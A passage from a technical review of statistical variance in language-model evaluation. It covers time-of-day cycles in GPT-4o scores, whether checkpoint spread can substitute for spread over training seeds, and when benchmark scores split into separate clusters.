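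The log-probability monitor is poor at catching short faults. If a fault lasts two hours, it affects two of the 24 replies in a window and moves their average by a twelfth of its full effect. A fault that affects a tenth of requests all day is diluted about as much. A one-token reply also can't show that a server cuts off long answers. Similarly, Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing the first token, which the monitor would miss.

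Outside monitoring therefore can't establish how often temporary faults shift benchmark scores. Estimating how much a fault changed a particular evaluation's score requires knowing when the fault started, when it ended, and what share of requests it affected. Usually only the provider's records contain all three.

### A physics question every three hours

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, looked for regular cycles in the performance of a model that was supposed to stay fixed. They used OpenAI's August 6, 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, now an older model, at temperature 1. From August 5 to October 31, 2025, they sent it the same question ten times every three hours. They lost nine sessions to an interruption at the start of October, which left 693 sessions and 6,930 answers.

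The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and asked how long two batteries could power two bulbs in four circuits. Only one of the four answer statements was correct, but the model could select several. Each correct decision to select or reject a statement earned 0.25, so an answer scored between 0 and 1. The mean score was 0.632, and the SD of single answers was 0.260. The averages of the ten answers in each session had an SD of 0.0829.

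Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant linear trend (p = 0.30), and the fitted slope amounts to a change of only about 0.015 over the whole period. Chauvin and colleagues also flagged no change when they monitored the same snapshot from June to December 2025. However, their method would have missed a daily cycle because each 24-hour window contains one whole cycle.

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for cycles using Fourier analysis, which splits a series into sine waves of different frequencies and measures the strength, or power, of each. They divided the series into overlapping segments of about 22 days and averaged the power across segments at each of 88 frequencies. They then shuffled the session averages 1,000 times to see how much power would appear if their order were random. They counted a peak as significant if its power exceeded the value that only 5% of shuffles reached at that frequency.

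Six peaks passed. Their powers total 0.001392, which is 20.3% of the variance of the session averages (0.0829²). Together, the six waves span 0.139 from highest to lowest, or about 14% of the full scale.

| Period | Power | Cycles per week |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 0.96 |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 1.28 |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 5.44 |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 8.00 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 17.60 |
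| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 19.52 |

There is no peak at 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to a daily rhythm whose strength varies over the week. A daily rhythm repeats seven times a week, and this variation moves part of its power to six and eight cycles per week, or periods of 28 and 21 hours. The highest peak is at 21.0 hours, and they attribute the one at 30.9 hours to the 28-hour wave and the limited resolution of the analysis. They link the two longest periods to the weekly cycle and the two shortest to a daily rhythm that isn't a smooth sine wave.

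Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that heavy load might explain the variation, since a busy provider might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model, which could lower answer quality. Average scores were higher from 06:00 to 18:00 German time than at night, and the best weekday and hour was Wednesday at 09:00, when most North Americans are asleep. They call this reasoning speculative and note that OpenAI may run the snapshot on dedicated machines. They also acknowledge that their evidence is limited to one question, with ten answers per session.

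### Rechecking the evidence for a cycle

None of the calculations in this part appears in the paper. They use only its published figures and settings.

If all answers were independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average of ten answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.00676. The observed variance of the session averages is 0.0829², or 0.00687, which is 1.7% higher. Any effect shared by the answers in a session, periodic or not, would contribute to that excess, so the best estimate is that shared effects account for about 2% of the variance of the session averages.

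That estimate is imprecise, because a variance from 693 averages is uncertain by about 5%. A share of up to roughly 13% is still compatible with the data. But if 20.3% of the variance came from real cycles, the session averages should have had an SD of about 0.091 instead of 0.083. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The six peaks could also occur without a cycle. With a 5% threshold applied separately to 88 frequencies, about four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass more than a quarter of the time. Neighboring frequencies are somewhat correlated, which changes that probability slightly and makes adjacent false peaks, such as those at 7.3 and 5.5 days, more likely.

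The 20.3% also comes mostly from the method. Six peaks as low as the lowest one in the table would still "explain" 18% of the variance. For independent scores with this SD, the expected power at each frequency is about 0.00012. Subtracting that amount from each of the six peaks leaves 10%, which is probably still too high because the analysis selected the peaks for being large.

The 20.3% does not need to be halved, even though Tschisgale and Wulff describe power as squared amplitude and a sine wave's variance is only half its squared amplitude. They calculated the spectrum with SciPy, a Python library whose documentation gives the square root of a peak in a power spectrum as the wave's root-mean-square amplitude. On that scale, the power already equals the variance. The published numbers fit this reading, since independent scores would then have a 5% threshold near 0.00021, almost exactly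 where the lowest significant peak lies. Only the amplitudes in the paper would need correction, because they would be too small by a factor of √2.

The periods provide little support for a weekly pattern. Any pattern that repeats every week consists of waves with a whole number of cycles per week. The 88 frequencies are 0.32 cycles per week apart, so a wave in a real weekly pattern should normally produce its highest power within 0.16 of a whole number. Two of the six peaks, at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours, are that close, which is also the number expected from six frequencies chosen at random. The peak at 9.6 hours is especially hard to explain. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute it to a 12-hour wave whose strength varies over the week and calculate that such a wave would produce peaks at 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but the correct periods are 12.9 and 11.2 hours.

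The gap between the best and worst times of the week is also weak evidence. Each of the 56 combinations of weekday and hour has about 124 answers, so each average has an SE of 0.023. Chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of 56 such averages by about 0.11.

The paper's strongest evidence for a cycle is that the highest peak lies exactly at one of the predicted frequencies. But if the scores were pure noise, the largest of 88 powers would be at least this high in a third to a half of such studies. The published figures are therefore compatible with no cycle or with a modest one, since shared effects with an SD of up to about 0.03 would also fit the data. A steady 24-hour wave with an amplitude of 0.02 would probably have produced a significant peak, so a large daily rhythm that stays the same all week is unlikely for this question.

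Tschisgale and Wulff suggest asking other questions and repeating the measurements on locally hosted models, where a cycle caused by shared servers should disappear. A more direct test could group their existing answers by day of the week and hour, then check whether the 56 averages vary more than they would if the answers were independent. Until such a test finds a clear effect, a daily or weekly cycle remains a plausible hypothesis, as does Anthropic's unmeasured impression that pass rates depend on the time of day.

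## Can successive training checkpoints stand in for repeated runs?

Developers save checkpoints (copies of a model's weights) at regular intervals during training and test many of them on benchmarks. To judge whether a new training method helps, they need to know how much the result would vary if they trained again with other seeds, but repeated training takes a lot of compute. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) needed about 1,136 GPU-hours to train one model with three billion parameters. They trained extra seeds for only one combination of model size and data mixture. For everything else, the error bar is the SD over the last six checkpoints of a single run.

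The SD across successive checkpoints takes almost no extra compute to obtain, and it describes how much a score fluctuates late in training. It is less clear whether this SD also estimates the spread over seeds.

### Why checkpoints are not independent repeats

Each checkpoint is trained from the one before, so lasting quirks of a run carry over. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between models with different seeds stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000, while each run's agreement with its own final answers kept rising. Each run settled on its own set of answers, so its late checkpoints share many answers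 that another seed would not give.

All the checkpoints also face the same questions, so their SD doesn't reflect how the score would change on a new set.

The mean score may also still be rising from one checkpoint to the next. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models and saved 21 checkpoints of each. They used a rank correlation to measure how steadily the scores rose, with 1 meaning that every checkpoint beat all earlier ones. It was 0.99 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, but 0.09 on MMLU, where the models still scored close to chance. The SD of a model's HellaSwag scores across all 21 checkpoints would therefore include its progress during training as well as the noise.

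Finally, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes each weight update smaller. In the runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, the amount that the models' internal representations changed between checkpoints roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000 and then shrinking. If the learning rate fell to zero, all further checkpoints would be identical and their SD would be zero, even though models trained with different seeds would still differ.

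A simple model separates these effects. Let the score of run $j$ at checkpoint $t$ be

$$y_{jt}=\mu_t+b_j+e_{jt}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average over all seeds at that point in training, $b_j$ is the lasting advantage or disadvantage of the run's seed, with SD $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, and $e_{jt}$ is a short-term fluctuation with SD $\sigma_{\text{ckpt}}$. Within one run, $b_j$ is the same at every checkpoint, so it cancels out of the distances between the scores and their mean. If there is no trend and the fluctuations are independent, the checkpoint SD estimates $\sigma_{\text{ckpt}}$ alone. But as an estimate of what the training recipe achieves on average, the mean of $k$ checkpoints has a variance of

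$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ckpt}}^2}{k}$$

More measurements shrink only the second term, as with runs that share a session. Dividing the checkpoint SD by $\sqrt{k}$ leaves out the first term.

### The case for checkpoint noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for using checkpoints. It defines a benchmark's noise as the relative SD of the scores of a model's final checkpoints (their SD divided by their mean), so that benchmarks with different scales can be compared. The fluctuations can be as large as the gains that papers report. For models with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints.

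Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models of that size to compare this measure with the spread over seeds. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. For each benchmark, they averaged each model's scores over its last 20 checkpoints, then took the SD of the ten averages in each group.

They also calculated a total variation from the changes between neighbouring checkpoints over a whole run:

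$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|U(t)-U(t-1)|-\frac{U(T)-U(0)}{T}$$

where $U(t)$ is the score at checkpoint $t$. The first term is the average size of a change, and the second subtracts the average net gain, so a score that climbed without ever falling would have a total variation of zero. Like the RMS successive difference, this measure compares neighbours, but it uses absolute changes instead of squares.

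The subtraction is too large when the noise is much larger than the rise in the true score. Suppose the noise is normal and independent with an SD of 0.5 points, and the true score rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint. The average absolute change between consecutive checkpoints is then 0.57 points, barely more than the 0.56 it would be if the true score were flat. Subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.47, which is about 17% too low.

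Across benchmarks, the relative SD of the final checkpoints had an R² of 0.82 with the spread over starting weights, 0.86 with the spread over data orders and 0.95 with total variation. R² is the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line fit to the other. Heineman and colleagues conclude that checkpoint noise can stand in for seed noise and takes less compute to measure.

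### What the correlations leave open

R² doesn't depend on the scale of either measure, so it would be 1 even if the seed SD were three times the checkpoint SD on every benchmark. The 0.82 and 0.86 values are good evidence that benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between seeds. They don't show that the two SDs are equal, or that dividing the checkpoint SD by the square root of the number of checkpoints gives a valid SE. Some agreement is expected anyway, because a benchmark with few questions or a low mean score will have a high relative SD on either measure. The 0.95 value is for two measures of fluctuation during training, so it provides no evidence about seeds.

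Converting checkpoint SD to seed SD would require the ratio of the two on each benchmark. The appendix plots these measures against each other but doesn't report the ratios. Its seed SDs are also calculated from scores averaged over 20 checkpoints, so in the model above they estimate $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ckpt}}^2/20}$. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint of each run should expect a larger SD of $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ckpt}}^2}$.

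To calculate how many checkpoints to use, Heineman and colleagues assumed in their appendix that checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed. They then drew random subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. For 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages, subsets of 20 reliably had an SD within 20% of the SD of all 30. But random subsets mix earlier and later checkpoints, so this check can't detect a trend or a correlation between neighbouring checkpoints.

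Its results also suggest that some of the scores are far from normally distributed. For nearly every benchmark, the SD of five checkpoints was almost always less than twice the SD of all 30. For MMLU and two averages over many benchmarks, this happened only 83% of the time, which is the chance (25/30) that five random checkpoints leave out a particular one. A single extreme score would explain this, because any five checkpoints that included it would have an SD about $\sqrt{30/5}=2.4$ times the full SD. Given the published noise for MMLU, 2.3% of the mean, that checkpoint's score would be roughly 13% away from the others. If so, the MMLU SD mostly reflects one odd result, possibly a failed evaluation, and is a poor guide to ordinary fluctuation.

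### Seed spread and checkpoint spread side by side

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves later training on ordinary text. They measured the gain over a model without the warm-up at six checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 10,000, and called the gain stable if its mean across these checkpoints exceeded its SD. For one data mixture, they also repeated training with and without the warm-up using three seeds, which allows a direct comparison between checkpoints and repeated runs.

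If the six checkpoints were independent repeats, the SD across seeds of the six-checkpoint average should be close to the checkpoint SD divided by √6. The table compares the two in percentage points, using the published figures and combining the checkpoint SDs of the three seeds.

| Benchmark | Checkpoint SD of the gain | Checkpoint SD ÷ √6 | Seed SD of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
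| ReCoRD | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SciQ | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| COPA | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SocialIQA | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LAMBADA | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The seed SD is larger than the supposed SE on eight of the ten benchmarks, and typically about twice as large. If checkpoints were independent repeats and the benchmarks varied independently, the seed SD would be larger on eight or more benchmarks only about one time in 100. The undivided checkpoint SD is closer to the seed SD, which is typically about 0.8 times as large. But this ratio ranges from about 0.2 on LAMBADA to about 1.5 on HellaSwag, and an SD from three seeds is very imprecise, so 0.8 is not a general conversion factor.

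The error can reverse a conclusion. One test measured how well the models retrieved a list of nouns from earlier in a text, with lower values being better. With the first seed, the warm-up changed the result by −0.073, with a checkpoint SD of 0.024. Dividing by √6 gives an SE of 0.010, so the improvement seems to be more than seven SEs from zero. But the change was +0.014 with the second seed and −0.040 with the third. The seed SD was 0.044, over four times that SE. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and base their claim about retrieval on results across several tasks and data mixtures. Their main result was more consistent across seeds, with average gains on ordinary benchmarks of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

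### How large the seed spread can be

Madaan and colleagues measured an earlier baseline with their ten models, which saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Averaged over the 21 checkpoints, the SD across seeds was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.57 on MMLU and 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. They note that these values are generally well below the 95% confidence interval for one model.

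That comparison is between one SD and 1.96 SEs. Compared with one SE, the seed SD is larger on five of the 14 tests, and about 1.6 times as large on MMLU, Big Bench Hard and MATH. If a new seed changed the answers to different questions independently, the seed SD could be no larger than the SE. The ratio of 1.6 is also above the 1.37 needed for significance in the dispersion test with ten runs. A new seed therefore seems to shift many answers together on these three benchmarks. On MMLU, where the models were near chance, this might happen because the model trained from each seed prefers one answer letter.

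Other studies found larger swings. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random starting weights or data shuffling can change the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens by 2 to 4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

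They describe training variance as roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error from the choice of questions. They seem to get the factor of two by comparing that error with the full 7.7-point range of seed scores. The seed SD is 4.4 points, or 1.3 times 3.4. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the SE is 1.7 points and the seed SD is about 2.5 times as large. Their 95% interval for the seed SD runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so three seeds are too few to determine the ratio. Two scores are near 76 and one is far below, so training runs may also split into successes and failures, which an SD describes poorly.

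Changing one source of randomness may be enough to produce most of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the SD of the final loss over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five runs estimate an SD only to within about 35%, so this is weak evidence that the variances don't add. Still, it suggests that Madaan and colleagues did not miss most of the seed spread by keeping the data order fixed.

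### Removing a trend first

The checkpoint SD overstates even the fluctuation within one run if scores are still rising. In one of the longer runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues, a model without the warm-up had average scores of 49.7, 53.2, 54.4, 55.9 and 57.5 after 21, 42, 63, 84 and 100 billion tokens. The SD of these scores is 3.0 points, but most of it reflects learning.

One remedy is to fit a straight line to the scores and calculate the SD from their distances to the line. The squared distances add up to 1.37. Fitting the line uses up two of the five degrees of freedom, so dividing the sum by three and taking the square root gives an SD of 0.7 points.

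Successive differences need more care here than in a series with slow drift, because the checkpoints are so far apart that the score rises a lot between them. The four differences are 3.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6. Their root mean square divided by √2 is 1.5, still about twice the 0.7 from the line. Subtracting the average difference before squaring, and dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four, also gives 0.7.

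To compare two training methods, it is simpler to subtract their scores at matching checkpoints. The model with the warm-up led by 1.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6 points, a mean gain of 1.1 with an SD of 0.4. Subtracting removes the trend the two models share, whatever its shape, but would leave any trend in the gain itself.

A straight line fits badly when scores level off. Neither a fitted line nor an average should combine checkpoints from before and after a sudden change in the learning rate. In the main experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the learning rate fell only during the last 1,000 steps. For their smallest models, the gain averaged 0.64 points over the five checkpoints before the drop and was 1.64 points at the final checkpoint, so the six-checkpoint mean of 0.83 understates the gain in the finished models.

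If scores from neighbouring checkpoints are still positively correlated after detrending, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of checkpoints. No adjustment to a single run can recover $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$.

### What checkpoint spread is good for

Checkpoint noise is useful for choosing benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between different models by the checkpoint noise to get a signal-to-noise ratio. They then measured how often small models ranked two training datasets in the same order as large models did. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with this success rate (R² = 0.63). Ranking benchmarks only requires checkpoint SD to be higher for noisier ones, so its unknown ratio to seed SD matters much less.

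Averaging checkpoints also protects against picking an unusually good or bad final one. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models, the success rate on their 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints smooths the score curve, but it can make the scores look more precise than they are. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, averaged the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and showed that the resulting model scores approximately the average of their separate scores. Consecutive moving averages over $n$ checkpoints share all but one of their scores, so they differ by only $1/n$ of the difference between the score that enters the window and the one that leaves it. The averages therefore look steady even when they are imprecise. In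 one of the paper's tests on a 13-billion-parameter model, averaging at least five checkpoints lowered the SD of the overall score from 0.6 to 0.4 points. Averaging five independent scores would have lowered it to less than 0.3.

Repeating only the end of training takes less compute than repeating all of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose developers ran the last 10% of training three times, each time on different data. The SD was 0.1 points for the average score and up to 0.9 points for single benchmarks. The two extra runs used about a fifth of the compute of a full run. The three runs are separate repeats of the last stage, but they share the first 90% of training, so the SD probably understates the full spread over seeds.

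Another option is to train several seeds of a small model. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web data, using five seeds for each at 400 million parameters. On a combined benchmark score, the seed SDs were 0.0039 and 0.0036, the means differed by 0.0123, and the two groups did not overlap. That is strong evidence of a difference at this size, but the seed SD may not carry over to larger models. Nishida and colleagues found that fluctuations between checkpoints did not consistently shrink as models grew from 150 million to 13 billion parameters. In the runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, the only two outlier seeds occurred at the largest size, 410 million parameters, so tests on the smaller models would have missed that kind of failure.

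## When do scores fall into separate clusters?

The outlier seeds at 410 million parameters, and the Greek-language model whose three seeds scored 76, 69 and 76 percent, suggest that scores don't always gather around one centre. Scores can split into separate clusters at three levels, and clusters at one level don't imply clusters at another. On a single question or task, a model may succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time. Across whole runs of one frozen model, some may score high and others low. Among models trained from different seeds, some may learn a skill and others may not.

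### Questions that a model always passes or always fails

On the LeetCode problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a model's five attempts at a problem usually gave the same result, with a median ICC of 0.744. If the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the ICC equals $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, so $\alpha+\beta$ is about 0.34. Both parameters are then below 1, which makes the distribution U-shaped, with most problems' success rates close to 0 or 100 percent. The paper's beta fit also has both parameters far below 1, although the fit is sensitive in that range. The paper attributes the pattern partly to the benchmark, which has few problems of medium difficulty.

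### Why run scores still have one peak

Run scores stay in a single cluster even when a model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. Suppose it has a 98% chance of solving each of 120 questions and a 5% chance of solving each of another 80. It averages 121.6 correct answers out of 200, or 60.8%, and the SD across runs is only 1.2 points.

The number of successes in independent trials with unequal chances follows a Poisson binomial distribution. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) states that this distribution has either one most likely value or two adjacent ones, all within 1 of the mean. *A sharp uniform bound for the distribution of sums of Bernoulli trials* (2008) notes that the median is also within 1 of the mean. On a 200-question benchmark, the most likely score and the median score are therefore each within half a percentage point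 of the mean.

The proof uses a polynomial with one factor for each question. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a right answer to question $i$, and $a_k$ the probability of exactly $k$ right answers out of $n$. Then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i+p_iu)=a_0+a_1u+\dots+a_nu^n$$

Multiplying out the left side means choosing either $1-p_i$ (wrong) or $p_iu$ (right) from each factor, so the coefficient of $u^k$ collects every way of getting $k$ questions right. Each factor is zero at a real number, $u=-(1-p_i)/p_i$, so the polynomial has only real roots. With two questions it is a quadratic, and a quadratic has real roots only if $a_1^2\ge 4a_0a_2$. Newton's inequality extends this to any number of questions:

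$$a_k^2\ge a_{k-1}a_{k+1}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{n-k}\right)$$

Both brackets are greater than 1, so the ratio of each probability to the one before it, $a_{k+1}/a_k$, never rises as $k$ increases. This property is called log-concavity, and *Sum the Probabilities to m and Stop* (2024) traces it to work by Bonferroni in 1933. The probabilities climb while the ratio is above 1 and fall once it drops below 1, so they have only one peak.

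Success rates near 0% or 100% make the peak narrower. Tang and Tang point out that, for a given mean score, the number of right answers varies most when every question has the same chance of success. If all 200 questions in the example had a 60.8% chance, the SD across runs would be 3.5 points instead of 1.2.

The theorem requires right-or-wrong grading, equal weights and independent questions. If one task is worth half the total, the scores split according to the result of that task. Dependence between questions can also split the scores. For example, two questions that are always both right or both wrong give a total of 0 or 2, never 1. *Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution* (2011) studies longer sequences in which each trial depends on the one before.

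If a frozen model's answers are graded right or wrong and all questions count equally, two real peaks in its run scores point to a run-level effect, such as a server fault that lowers many results together. A gap among ten scores doesn't establish two peaks, because small samples from a single-peaked distribution often have gaps.

A run-level effect can also produce scores with only one peak. If two equally common groups of runs have normally distributed scores with the same SD, separate peaks appear only when the group means are more than two SDs apart. If one group contains a fifth of the runs, the means must be about three SDs apart. In the earlier example of busy periods, one run in five scored 3 points lower and question noise had an SD of 1.2 points, so the gap was 2.5 SDs and the scores would form a single lopsided peak. The dispersion test can detect such an effect without a second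 peak because it compares variances.

### Agent tasks that go off course

Long agent tasks often give partial credit through a series of checks, which are rarely independent. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks using 23 business applications. Each task has checks, such as whether an invoice exists with the right amount, and its score is the weighted share that pass.

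In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer record for a company but created one for a person. The check for that record was worth only 1 of 33 points. But the agent then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record, so four later checks, together worth 9 points, failed too.

Scores on another task, an expense claim, varied widely between runs, even though Shi and colleagues reset the software to the same state before each one. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Of the 12 runs listed for six models, six scored 0.10, five scored 0.70 or 0.80, and only one, at 0.30, was in between. Qwen's scores had an SD of 0.38, but the SD would have been at most about 0.18 if the 11 checks had passed independently at Qwen's average rate.

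Shi and colleagues call this a bifurcation. A small difference at an early decision puts the agent on an unproductive path, from which it may not have enough steps left to recover. The evidence is only suggestive, because they present this task as an illustration of high variance, no model had more than three runs, and pooling weak and strong models can produce clusters by itself. On a different task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68. The runs could have gone wrong at different points, which would spread partial credit over many levels instead of two.

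Links between checks also affect how often an agent completes a whole task. Shi and colleagues calculate that 12 independent checks, each with a 95% chance of passing, would all pass 54% of the time. If the checks always passed or failed together, all 12 would pass 95% of the time. The average partial-credit score would be the same in both cases.

Separate clusters of scores on single tasks mostly average out over a benchmark. Even if an agent were equally likely to score 0.10 or 0.75 on each of the 106 tasks, its average score would have an SD of only 3.2 points and a nearly normal distribution, provided the tasks were independent.

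### How the dip test works

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced a standard test for whether a distribution has more than one peak. The test uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of runs at or below each score. If the distribution has one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters make the curve steep at the first cluster, nearly flat in the gap and steep again at the second.

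The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the best-fitting single-peaked curve, which is the one that makes this distance as small as possible.

For two very tight clusters, the dip is half the smaller cluster's share of the runs. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump at only one point, so it can match the jump at the larger cluster but can at best pass through the middle of the jump at the smaller one. An even split therefore gives a dip of 0.25, the highest possible value, and an 80–20 split gives 0.10.

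The test calculates a p-value by comparing the dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, which is flat between two limits. The MIT course handout *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015) explains that common single-peaked distributions, such as the normal, are easier than the uniform to tell apart from distributions with several peaks.

The dip test may miss a split in ten runs that it would easily detect in 100. According to Maechler's *p-values for the dip test*, the dip exceeds 0.047 in only 10% of 100-point samples from a uniform distribution. An 80–20 split has a dip of 0.10, far above that threshold. But the threshold is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is near 0.15 for ten runs. Two low runs out of ten would not be significant even at the 10% level, however low they scored. By the same rough calculation, detecting an 80–20 split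 takes more than 20 runs.

With fewer runs, the dip test has almost nothing to measure. The dip of $n$ distinct scores cannot be less than $1/(2n)$. For three scores it always equals that minimum, so the three seeds of the Greek-language model cannot be tested. For four scores, it exceeds the minimum only if the middle gap is the widest, which happens in a third of uniform samples. A single low run never raises the dip, because it makes up $1/n$ of the scores and half of that is exactly the minimum.

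Tied scores cause the opposite error. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual for a widely used version of the test, includes an example in which the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a p-value of 0. Adding the same number to every value doesn't change the dip, so four runs scoring 72, 72, 73 and 73 would give the same result. Ties are common because benchmark scores move in steps of one question. If a frozen model's scores had a single bell-shaped peak with an SD of one question, four runs would form two tied pairs about 14% of the time.

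The test can also miss real clusters in large samples. In another of the manual's examples, 100 values come in equal numbers from two normal distributions three SDs apart, and the result is usually not significant. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports a simulation with 31,000 values in which the test began to detect two equal groups at a separation of about 2.4 SDs. The p-value is also valid only if the scores are independent. A series that wanders slowly can leave gaps that make its scores look clustered.

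### Training seeds that succeed or fail

Testing for clusters across seeds therefore requires many more training runs than most developers can do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) made this feasible by using small models. They trained models with 200 seeds at each of several sizes to add numbers, using examples up to length 35, then tested them at length 40. For a counting task, they used 250 seeds per size.

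None of the smallest models could solve the longer addition problems. Once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some seeds succeeded and others failed, so the scores formed two clusters. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use.) As models grew further, the share of successful seeds rose gradually. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, while the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained one model at each size could see either a gradual improvement or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds.

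Average accuracy can even fall while the successful seeds keep improving. On the counting task, this happened over part of the range of model widths, because fewer seeds succeeded as the models got wider.

Zhao and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around 25% or higher even with 10% MMLU questions.

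The gap between the groups mostly reflects whether models followed the answer format. Models near 0% failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, while those at 25% gave valid answers but may have been little better at identifying the correct option. A grader that compared the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters would probably score many of the failing models near 25% too.

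Resetting part of a small model was a substitute for repeating its full pretraining, which would have cost too much. The 80 models share most of their original weights, and the training mixture made the answer format compete with ordinary text, so the size of the split may be different in normal training. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained had a seed SD of only 0.57 points on MMLU, which rules out a similar split among them.

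Such a split is easy to miss with only a few seeds. If half of all seeds succeed, three seeds have a one in four chance of all landing in the same group. Rerunning a single trained model would never show the split.

### Why only some seeds learn a skill

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of the open language model Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a string of text followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for thousands of steps and then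 jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of single heads from the first checkpoint that solved the task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Inserting the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together recovered most of the difference in performance, with the rest of the earlier checkpoint unchanged. One of the important heads had learned to look at the previous token and another to copy. The experiment is good evidence that learning these patterns was the bottleneck, at least for elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues mostly used a single example for each task, because the timing of the jump varied between examples.

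When the score jumps at a random time in training, scores at any fixed point can form two clusters, because the jump has already happened for some seeds but not others. An average over checkpoints from one run can also be misleading if the jump falls among them.

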